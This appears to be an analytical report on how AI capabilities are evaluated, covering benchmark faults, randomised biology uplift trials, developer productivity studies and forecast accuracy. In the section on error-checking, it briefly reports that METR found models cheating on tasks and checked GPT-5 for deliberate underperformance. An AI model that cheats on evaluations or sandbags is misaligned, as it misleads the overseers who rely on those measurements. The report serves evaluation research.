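Refusals are a common source of spurious failures. Researchers at AISI found that they had underestimated models' hacking ability because the models openly refused in some runs and stopped engaging with the task in others. METR expects a small amount of extra training to remove ethical refusals, so refusals offer little protection once an attacker has the model's weights. But if attackers can reach the model only through the developer's service, refusals lower their success rate. In that case, an evaluator should report capability and the effect of refusals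 separately.

Faulty tools and software can lower an agent's score as much as refusals can. Kirgis and colleagues report that in many evaluations tool errors account for half or more of the failed tasks. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, improved an agent's result on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing software packages. In other hacking tests, performance kept rising as agents used more tokens, up to 50 million, so the result of a run with a much lower token limit may reflect that limit more than the model's ability.

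Tests that reject correct answers are harder to notice, because the agent appears to have made a mistake. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious faults:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the instructions.
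- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions had not requested. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set. A model with no prior knowledge of the answers would therefore be unlikely to score much above 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%. Strict tests lowered their scores, but OpenAI found evidence that training on the answers had raised them.

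OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. An automated filter picked out 286 of its 731 tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all the tasks are broken. Some of the faults let bad solutions pass, so scores weren't necessarily 30% too low. Leading models had reached 80.3%, and even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score that high.

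### A procedure for both kinds of error

METR's guidelines deliberately make it easier to overturn a failure than a success. Evaluators may rerun a task after a suspicious success only if they find a clear bug or new human attempts show the task is easier than they thought. Otherwise, a developer who wanted a low score could dismiss inconvenient successes as spurious. This rule is sensible for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, but it gives a cautious estimate rather than a best estimate of the model's capability.

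Suppose an evaluator records 30 successes in 100 runs, but 6 of the successes are false and 7 of the 70 recorded failures should have counted as successes. The correct count is 31. Checking only the successes would give 24, and checking only the failures would give 37. Checking the logs for both errors takes little extra work. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and also found many cases of cheating.

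The following procedure combines the advice of Kirgis and colleagues with METR's practice and treats both kinds of error alike:

1. Before the runs, write down what counts as success, which routes the rules forbid, and how to count refusals, crashes and unusable answers. Tell the agent which routes are forbidden, since METR believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.
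2. Save the complete log of each run, including tool errors and everything the grader saw and decided.
3. Read every run if possible. Otherwise read a random sample of the successes and another of the failures, and weight the findings by the size of each group. If one group is small, read all of it.
4. Hide the recorded results and have two people separately answer the same questions about each run. Did the task and the tools work? Did the agent make a serious attempt? Did it achieve what the test was meant to measure, and would its route exist outside the test?
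5. If an AI model does the reading, have people check its labels on logs that nobody used to write its instructions. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 caught 92% of the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues judged faulty, but about a third of the tasks it flagged were sound.
6. After fixing a fault, rerun every attempt at the affected task, including the successes. Rerunning only the failures gives the agent a second chance, which alone would raise a 30% success rate to 51%.
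7. Report the recorded score beside the corrected one. If the readers can't settle some runs, give the corrected score with those runs as failures and again with them as successes. In the network test, one of the three successful runs might have taken a stray copy of the file from an open folder. If the readers can't agree on whether real firms leave such copies around, the result is two or three successes in ten.

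## Randomised trials of AI help in biology

The log of a run shows how a model solved a problem, but not what a person with little training could do with that model. This matters a great deal in biology, because much of the early evidence of danger came from written questions. For example, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by a co-author of the laboratory trial described below.

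A model's score on a question set measures how well it answers well-written questions, which leaves out most of the difficulties a novice faces. An expert has written each question in technical language and included the relevant facts, and the task ends with the answer. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, tell good advice from bad, and carry out the advice by hand.

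### What a control group adds

A novice who succeeds with an AI model might have succeeded without it. In one part of the laboratory trial, 53 of 77 novices with access to AI models learned to grow human cells, as did 42 of 76 who had only the internet. At the internet-only rate, about 43 of the 77 would have succeeded without AI, so the models account for about ten of the 53 successes. An evaluator who saw only the group with AI might credit the models with all 53.

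The comparison is fair only if the groups are alike in other ways. People who choose to use AI may be keener or better at laboratory work than people who don't. In a *randomised controlled trial*, researchers assign people to the groups at random, so that any remaining difference between the groups comes from chance or from the models. The size of the uplift also depends on what the control group is allowed to use. If the control group couldn't use search engines and videos, the measured uplift would include much help that anyone can find online.

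### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It lasted eight weeks, from late June to late August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

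All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other group of 77 could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous biological questions, were turned off. The laboratory was fully equipped, but participants were given only a goal for each task. They had to work out the method and choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked.

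The tasks used low-risk materials and resembled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Before the trial began, Hong and colleagues registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome.

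Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The *risk ratio*, the success rate with models divided by the rate without, was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Active Site notes that the result surprised many experts, who had expected more uplift.

The table gives the results for each task. A milestone here is an easier, partial version of the task, which Hong and colleagues also defined in advance.

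| Task | Completed, internet only | Completed, with models | Reached milestone, internet only | Reached milestone, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | – | – |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% | 64% | 75% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 9% | 18% |

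The best evidence of a benefit comes from growing cells. People with models succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting those who never succeeded as still trying at the end. They needed a median of three attempts instead of four. The difference in completion just missed significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% succeeded with models and 62% without, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

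That last result calls for some caution, partly because Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. With four independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Leaving out people who dropped out can also upset the balance created by random assignment, although nearly equal numbers left each group here (12 and 13). The gains in speed and in the number of attempts make a real effect on this task plausible, but they aren't independent confirmation because they come from the same people.

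### Progress short of completion

Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. More participants with models than without completed every step except the final step of assembling DNA. The estimated probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

The steps are far from independent, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it would be if they were. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the four before it, so a few energetic people can tip several comparisons in their group's favour. Some early steps also measure activity more than skill, such as starting the task or requesting materials, whether or not they are the right ones. In the DNA task, people with models sent their first request sooner than people without them but asked for the correct materials at about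 the same rate.

This means that models helped more novices get started and helped some of them get further. That could matter if people who get further in eight weeks would finish in sixteen weeks, but the trial can't show whether they would.

### A pooled estimate

Because so few people completed the core sequence, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model estimates the effect on each task partly from the effects on the others, which is a form of shrinkage, and it allows for some participants being more skilled. For a typical task of this kind, it estimates that access to AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any benefit at all is about 86%. (The raw interval for the core sequence also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.)

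The researchers decided on this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome they had registered. However, three other versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

AI is estimated to multiply a novice's chance of finishing the core sequence by 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 66 of a thousand similar novices would finish without AI after eight weeks in the same laboratory, about 87 would finish with it, with an interval from about 45 to 155. The baseline rate of 6.6% is also uncertain, because it comes from five successes among 76 people, which is compatible with rates from about 2% to 15%.

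The pooled interval makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 made the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks. A factor of 1.5 or 2 is still quite possible, and so is no effect. The estimate also describes only the average novice. A planner who worries about one unusually able person among thousands needs to know what the best users can do, and 77 people are too few to show that.

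### Why the result doesn't prove that models are useless

Nine people in the trial completed the core sequence, 4 of the 77 with models and 5 of the 76 without. If two more people with models had completed it, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, of about 19% without models and 40% with them. A sample of 150 would then have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The completion rate in the internet group was only 6.6%. At that rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to a completion rate of about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, to about 17%. A trial with the 95% power that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would need about 440 people in each group to detect a doubling of the completion rate.

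The participants also got less out of the models than they might have. Individual use over the whole trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of participants with models never uploaded a picture, although pictures could have helped the models diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over time, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that they were missing something useful.

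In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found that neither the amount of model use nor the number of pictures predicted success. This is only weak evidence against the idea that better users would have done much better, because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit of asking.

A different explanation is that the models often gave wrong advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and report that such errors were frequent, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. The results across tasks fit this explanation. Most novices managed to grow cells even without AI, although the task takes manual skill and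 a trained eye. Assembling DNA requires more planning and sequence analysis, and the models often proposed the wrong sequences and materials for it.

If novices fail because they lack hands-on skill, a better model will help them only a little, but if they fail because the model's advice is wrong, the next model may help them a lot. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model gave correct advice where a mid-2025 model had recommended the wrong DNA pieces and the wrong method. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models would help on tasks where bad advice was the main obstacle.

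### Novices at a screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same period, gives a very different impression. The researchers, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several LLMs.

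Zhang and colleagues describe the people with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The uplift that matters for estimating harm is the difference of about 12 percentage points.

On a set of questions about handling human pathogens, novices scored 41% with models and 10% without. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most sets. The experts also worked without AI, so the comparison doesn't show that novices with AI match experts with AI.

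The sample is smaller than the number of questions suggests. Only ten people, with backgrounds such as English and film, did the written questions, switching between working with and without models. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most novices lack. Participants also inevitably knew whether they had a model, so their expectations may have influenced how hard they tried.

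Zhang and colleagues also tested the models alone, and on most question sets the best model scored higher than novices did with help. On general molecular biology, models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. The novices had evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them. More than 80% tried to check the models' answers, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A planner who assumed that novices would score as well as the best model would therefore have overestimated them on most sets.

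On Humanity's Last Exam, however, a set of very difficult questions from many fields, novices with models did better than the best model alone, scoring 28% against 21%. This result is less reliable than the others because some participants had found questions from the set online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. Even so, the score a model gets alone isn't an upper limit on what people can do with it.

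### Ten volunteers at Los Alamos

The third study took place in a real laboratory but had only ten participants. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with o1, an older model than those in the other studies. They had three days to get harmless bacteria to produce a protein and could repeat the procedure once if they failed.

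Three of the five people with the model finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If the model made no difference, a lead at least this large would occur about 26% of the time. After two attempts, four people with the model and three without had finished, and a chemical test confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without. The results are consistent with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm.

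Romero-Severson and colleagues mainly wanted to learn how to run such a study, and their observations are more useful than the counts. Staff helped volunteers who got stuck, which probably narrowed any difference between the groups. In preparatory work, another version of ChatGPT repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers also complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

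They recommend choosing a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish. Such a task is a sensitive test for even a small change in percentage points. In the Active Site trial, five finishers with models would have been a significant result if nobody in the internet group had finished the core sequence. In the cell-growing task, where more than half of the control group succeeded, a lead of nearly 14 points was not quite significant. Low completion rates were still the trial's main weakness. They cause trouble when the planner wants to know a ratio, because a few more or fewer successes can double or halve it.

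### How all three results can be right

The Los Alamos pilot is compatible with almost any effect, so the conflict is between the other two studies. Chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If models had multiplied the odds of completing the core sequence by 4.16, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, but only four did.

The choice of models doesn't explain the difference either. Both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, although few participants in Zhang and colleagues' on-screen study used Opus 4. Safeguards probably made little difference, because Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers, and about 90% of the people with models in the on-screen study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

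Written questions favour the models more than laboratory tasks do, because they test whether someone can find or work out the answer, which is what a language model does best. Laboratory work also depends on dexterity, timing and noticing what looks wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

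Time and feedback probably matter too. Active Site's control group had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could learn from a failed experiment that their plan or technique needed to change. The people answering questions on a screen got no such feedback. Suppose each attempt succeeds 5% of the time without a model and 17% with one, as in the on-screen study. With 20 independent attempts, 64% of people would succeed at least once without a model and 98% with one. The ratio between the groups would fall from 3.4 to 1.5, even though the model helps just as much on each attempt.

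One task in the on-screen study supports the idea that uplift depends on what other resources people have. Zhang and colleagues gave all the participants in a long virology exercise the scientific paper that contained the key method. This was the only exercise on which people with models did no better than the control group (53% and 58%). The models apparently added little once everyone had the right source. A few faults in how the exercise was run, including a missing part of the instructions, make this less certain.

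A planner can therefore use both results, for different steps. The on-screen study better shows how much models help with planning and analysis, and the Active Site trial better shows whether that help leads to finished laboratory work. Multiplying a novice's chance of physical success by 4.16 would overstate the effect, while applying a factor of 1.42 to work done entirely on a computer would probably understate it.

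The effect of AI help might also depend on the novice's background. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in the cell-growing task, but nearly all their participants were close to beginners, so the trial had little chance of detecting it.

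### Do trials overstate or understate the real effect?

In its post, METR treats this as an open question and takes seriously the possibility that trials understate what models can do outside the trial. People may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use a model well, and other companies may take months to build tools that make it more helpful.

The trial may also overstate what participants could do on their own. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and divided the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. Hong and colleagues warn that the results don't show that anyone could set up a working laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

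A free, fully equipped laboratory almost certainly raised the success rate in both groups, compared with someone working alone. Its effect on the uplift, the difference between the groups, is much harder to guess. The trial left out choosing equipment and planning a project, and a model might be most useful for those steps. Or those steps might depend on money and access, where advice helps little. An evaluator correcting the trial for realism should therefore adjust the success rate and the uplift separately.

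The trial also covers only one kind of danger, a novice learning laboratory work. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. Until someone runs them, there is no comparable measurement of how much models help experts.

### Cost, timing and newer models

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. METR considers that cost comparable to building a good set of biology questions, and estimates that one leading set cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million. It sees the need for skilled staff as a greater obstacle than the money.

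Timing is a more serious problem. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding on its release, but four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. METR proposes quick tests of each new model, with large trials about every six months to check how reliable those tests are. It accepts that this works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a worrying result, which is impossible once the weights are public.

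No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early November 2026. The newest evidence comes from testing the models themselves. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, and describes improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. These tasks are closer to laboratory work than exam questions are, but they can't be used to estimate uplift because they involve no novices and no control group.

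Repeating the Active Site trial with current models would show whether better advice is enough. The DNA task would be the most informative, because bad advice was a known obstacle there and only 18% of the control group completed it, which left plenty of room for improvement.

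## Forecasts compared with outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and checks them against events. Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial were known, it asked 77 people what share of novices would complete all three core tasks, with and without AI models. Thirty were *superforecasters* (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their forecasts with the results.

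| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert came between the other two groups on both questions.

The median forecast for novices with models was almost 22 percentage points too high, partly because forecasters also overestimated novices who had only the internet. If they had known the true rate for the internet-only group and still added the 15 points they expected from AI, they would have predicted about 22%, which would have removed a quarter of the error. If they had instead kept the 2.25 ratio they forecast between the groups, they would have predicted 15%, which would have removed more than half.

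The trial is strong evidence against an uplift of 15 points, since the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from roughly −9 to +6 points. It doesn't rule out a 2.25-fold increase, because the interval for the risk ratio extends to 2.62. An increase of that size would add only a few points if the true rate without models were well below 6.6%, which it could be.

Virologists knew the work best but made the largest errors, mainly because they expected almost a third of novices to finish without AI. They may have forgotten how hard the techniques are for a beginner. But their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.33, which is close to the factor of 1.42 that the trial's later pooled analysis gave for a typical task. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A planner looking for advice on uplift, rather than on the success rate, would have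 no clear reason to prefer the superforecasters.

The differences between the groups could also be partly luck. The median forecast for novices with models was 40% among virologists and 20% among everyone else, and even this gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled their own respondents, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples. They consider the order robust, but up to a quarter of the samples gave a different one. Because only one trial tested the forecasts, anyone inclined to guess low, for whatever reason, would have done well.

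### How much the result changed views of the danger

The same people estimated the chance that humans would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold range.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again after learning the result. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small revision seems reasonable, because the trial covered novices using mid-2025 models, while an outbreak in 2028 could involve trained people or much better models, or have nothing to do with AI.

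Respondents also estimated the risk given other possible results. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would be 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would slightly more than double the estimated risk of an outbreak, so forecasters evidently thought that much of the danger depended on factors other than novices' success in the laboratory.

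The median forecast for a 2026 repeat with newer models was a 7% success rate, and half of the forecasts were between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters agreed much more closely than the evidence justifies. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with true rates from about 1% to 13%, and the effect of better models adds further uncertainty.

### Software developers who felt faster

Software developers misjudged the effect of AI even after using it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. The developers worked on large public software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks of about two hours each and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use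 AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and models from the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 generation.

On average, the developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The lower end of the interval is close to no effect, but a 24% saving is far outside it.

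Outside experts did worse. On average, 34 economists forecast a saving of 39%, and 54 machine learning experts forecast 38%. They had a detailed description of the trial, and most could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer, so ignorance of the setting or lack of effort is unlikely to explain their error.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would take long, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of the code suggestions they received and spent about 9% of their time checking or cleaning up what the AI had written. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for a model to add. Becker and colleagues consider their results compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

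Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often ask testers or experts whether a model helped them. The METR trial is a good reason not to treat their answers as a measurement of uplift. People can easily notice that a model has written a page of code in seconds, but they have more trouble noticing the time they lose elsewhere or imagining how the same hour would have gone without AI.

### Measuring developers again

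METR started a second round in August 2025 with newer tools. It involved 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. As Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, the results are hard to interpret. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

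Selection probably made these estimated savings too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made dropping out more tempting. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much larger.

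The developers' original forecast of a 24% saving was clearly wrong for early 2025. But it lies well inside the interval for the returning developers in the second round, so it may have been less than a year early. If so, planners who designed safeguards around the measured slowdown could find them out of date before they were finished.

Self-reported gains from AI have grown. In early 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. The median estimate of how much it multiplied the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording. Speed and value differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an elaborate chart for a minor question. METR employees reported the smallest gains in value of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. Seven respondents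 claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

A newer METR experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of developers choosing their own tasks. Every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, which were randomly assigned. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the total uplift. Still, it suggests how quickly results from last year's models can become outdated.

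### Progress on tests

Forecasts of test scores have more often been too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for a tournament on long-term risks, and by mid-2025 it could check 38 of the questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI, though, and the superforecasters did so by more. The institute gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that models later reached in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

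| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

A forecaster who gives 9% to something that then happens has not necessarily made a mistake. The same advances in language models raised the scores on all three tests, so the three results together are little more evidence against the superforecasters than one would be. If the tests were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 740 that all three scores would be reached, which would be strong evidence against their forecasts.

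In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel to predict the best score any model would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. According to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030.

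The size of this error is uncertain. A reader commented on the post that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. That result is compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 62%. The question also asked for the best score of any model, which luck in a small sample could only raise. The direction of the error is more credible than its size, because the leading models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one of the problems.

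In biology, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when a model would match a strong team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test. Most expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had apparently already done it by the time the institute published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs* in July 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, seems to refer to this study when it writes that superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated uplift, although what they underestimated was a test score. The novices in the Active Site trial could use o3 in the summer of 2025, and forecasters greatly overestimated how many of them would finish the work.

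### GPT-2 and the elections of 2024

Two well-known warnings about misuse are harder to judge because neither gave a number. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, but released only a much smaller version. OpenAI warned that people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It did not predict how often this would happen or how much damage it would do.

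OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. When it published the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated, because the strongest version had not been public until then and OpenAI couldn't count misuse that nobody had noticed. The predicted kind of misuse did occur later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence campaigns that used its services, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience as a result. The warning was right about what people would try, but these campaigns are little evidence of large-scale harm.

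In January 2024 the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing AI-made content and the many elections due in that period. That month, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI-made imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary.

The available measurements suggest that AI played a small part in misinformation during the 2024 elections. Meta reported that during that year's major elections, AI-made content accounted for less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They argued that AI added little even in the deceptive cases, because people could have made much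 of that material cheaply without it.

These figures contradict expectations of a flood of fakes, but they don't refute the Forum's ranking, which covered false information from every source. Meta also had an interest in reporting a low figure, and its fact-checkers saw only part of what circulated. Nor does the share of posts measure how many votes changed, since one convincing fake in a close election could matter more than many that nobody believed.

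### Is practical effect usually overrated?

Taken together, these cases suggest that people underrate progress on tests and overrate its immediate practical effect. A survey of predictions for the end of 2025 allows a better check, because the same 421 people answered both kinds of question. Epoch AI reports their median forecasts:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
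| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

On tests, these forecasters were about right twice, too low twice and too high once. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have been too high mainly because the forecasters misjudged the test. OpenAI's later audit of the faulty tasks implies that a score of 88% was hardly possible without prior knowledge of the answers. The largest error on a test was for hacking, where the forecast was too low. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents failed to extrapolate existing trends, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing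 high scores.

On practical effects, respondents badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculates that even with a correct one, the threefold growth expected by the more optimistic respondents would have led to a forecast of only $19.2 billion. Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. That rating is a company's judgement about its models and doesn't show that anyone came closer to making a weapon.

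Revenue shows that people find AI worth paying for, but not that they get more done with it. The developers in METR's first trial were slower with AI, yet most of them kept using Cursor. AI research provides a better counterexample. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

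The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. If he is right, well-informed people underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic's staff seem to have overestimated, though they were estimating their own productivity. Those with the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, far above the 1.9-fold acceleration in results. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

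Some forecasts have overestimated AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid advances. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, calculate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of what the leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

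The part of the pattern about tests therefore describes cautious forecasters better than enthusiasts. The part about practical effect rests mainly on two trials, which both measured how much a model helped a particular person with a difficult task soon after the model's release. It does not hold for revenue, and probably not for AI research, where companies had time to reorganise their work around the models. An evaluator might reasonably expect a new model to help an untrained person less than its test scores suggest, but has much less reason to expect such a shortfall in an organisation that has used similar models for a year.

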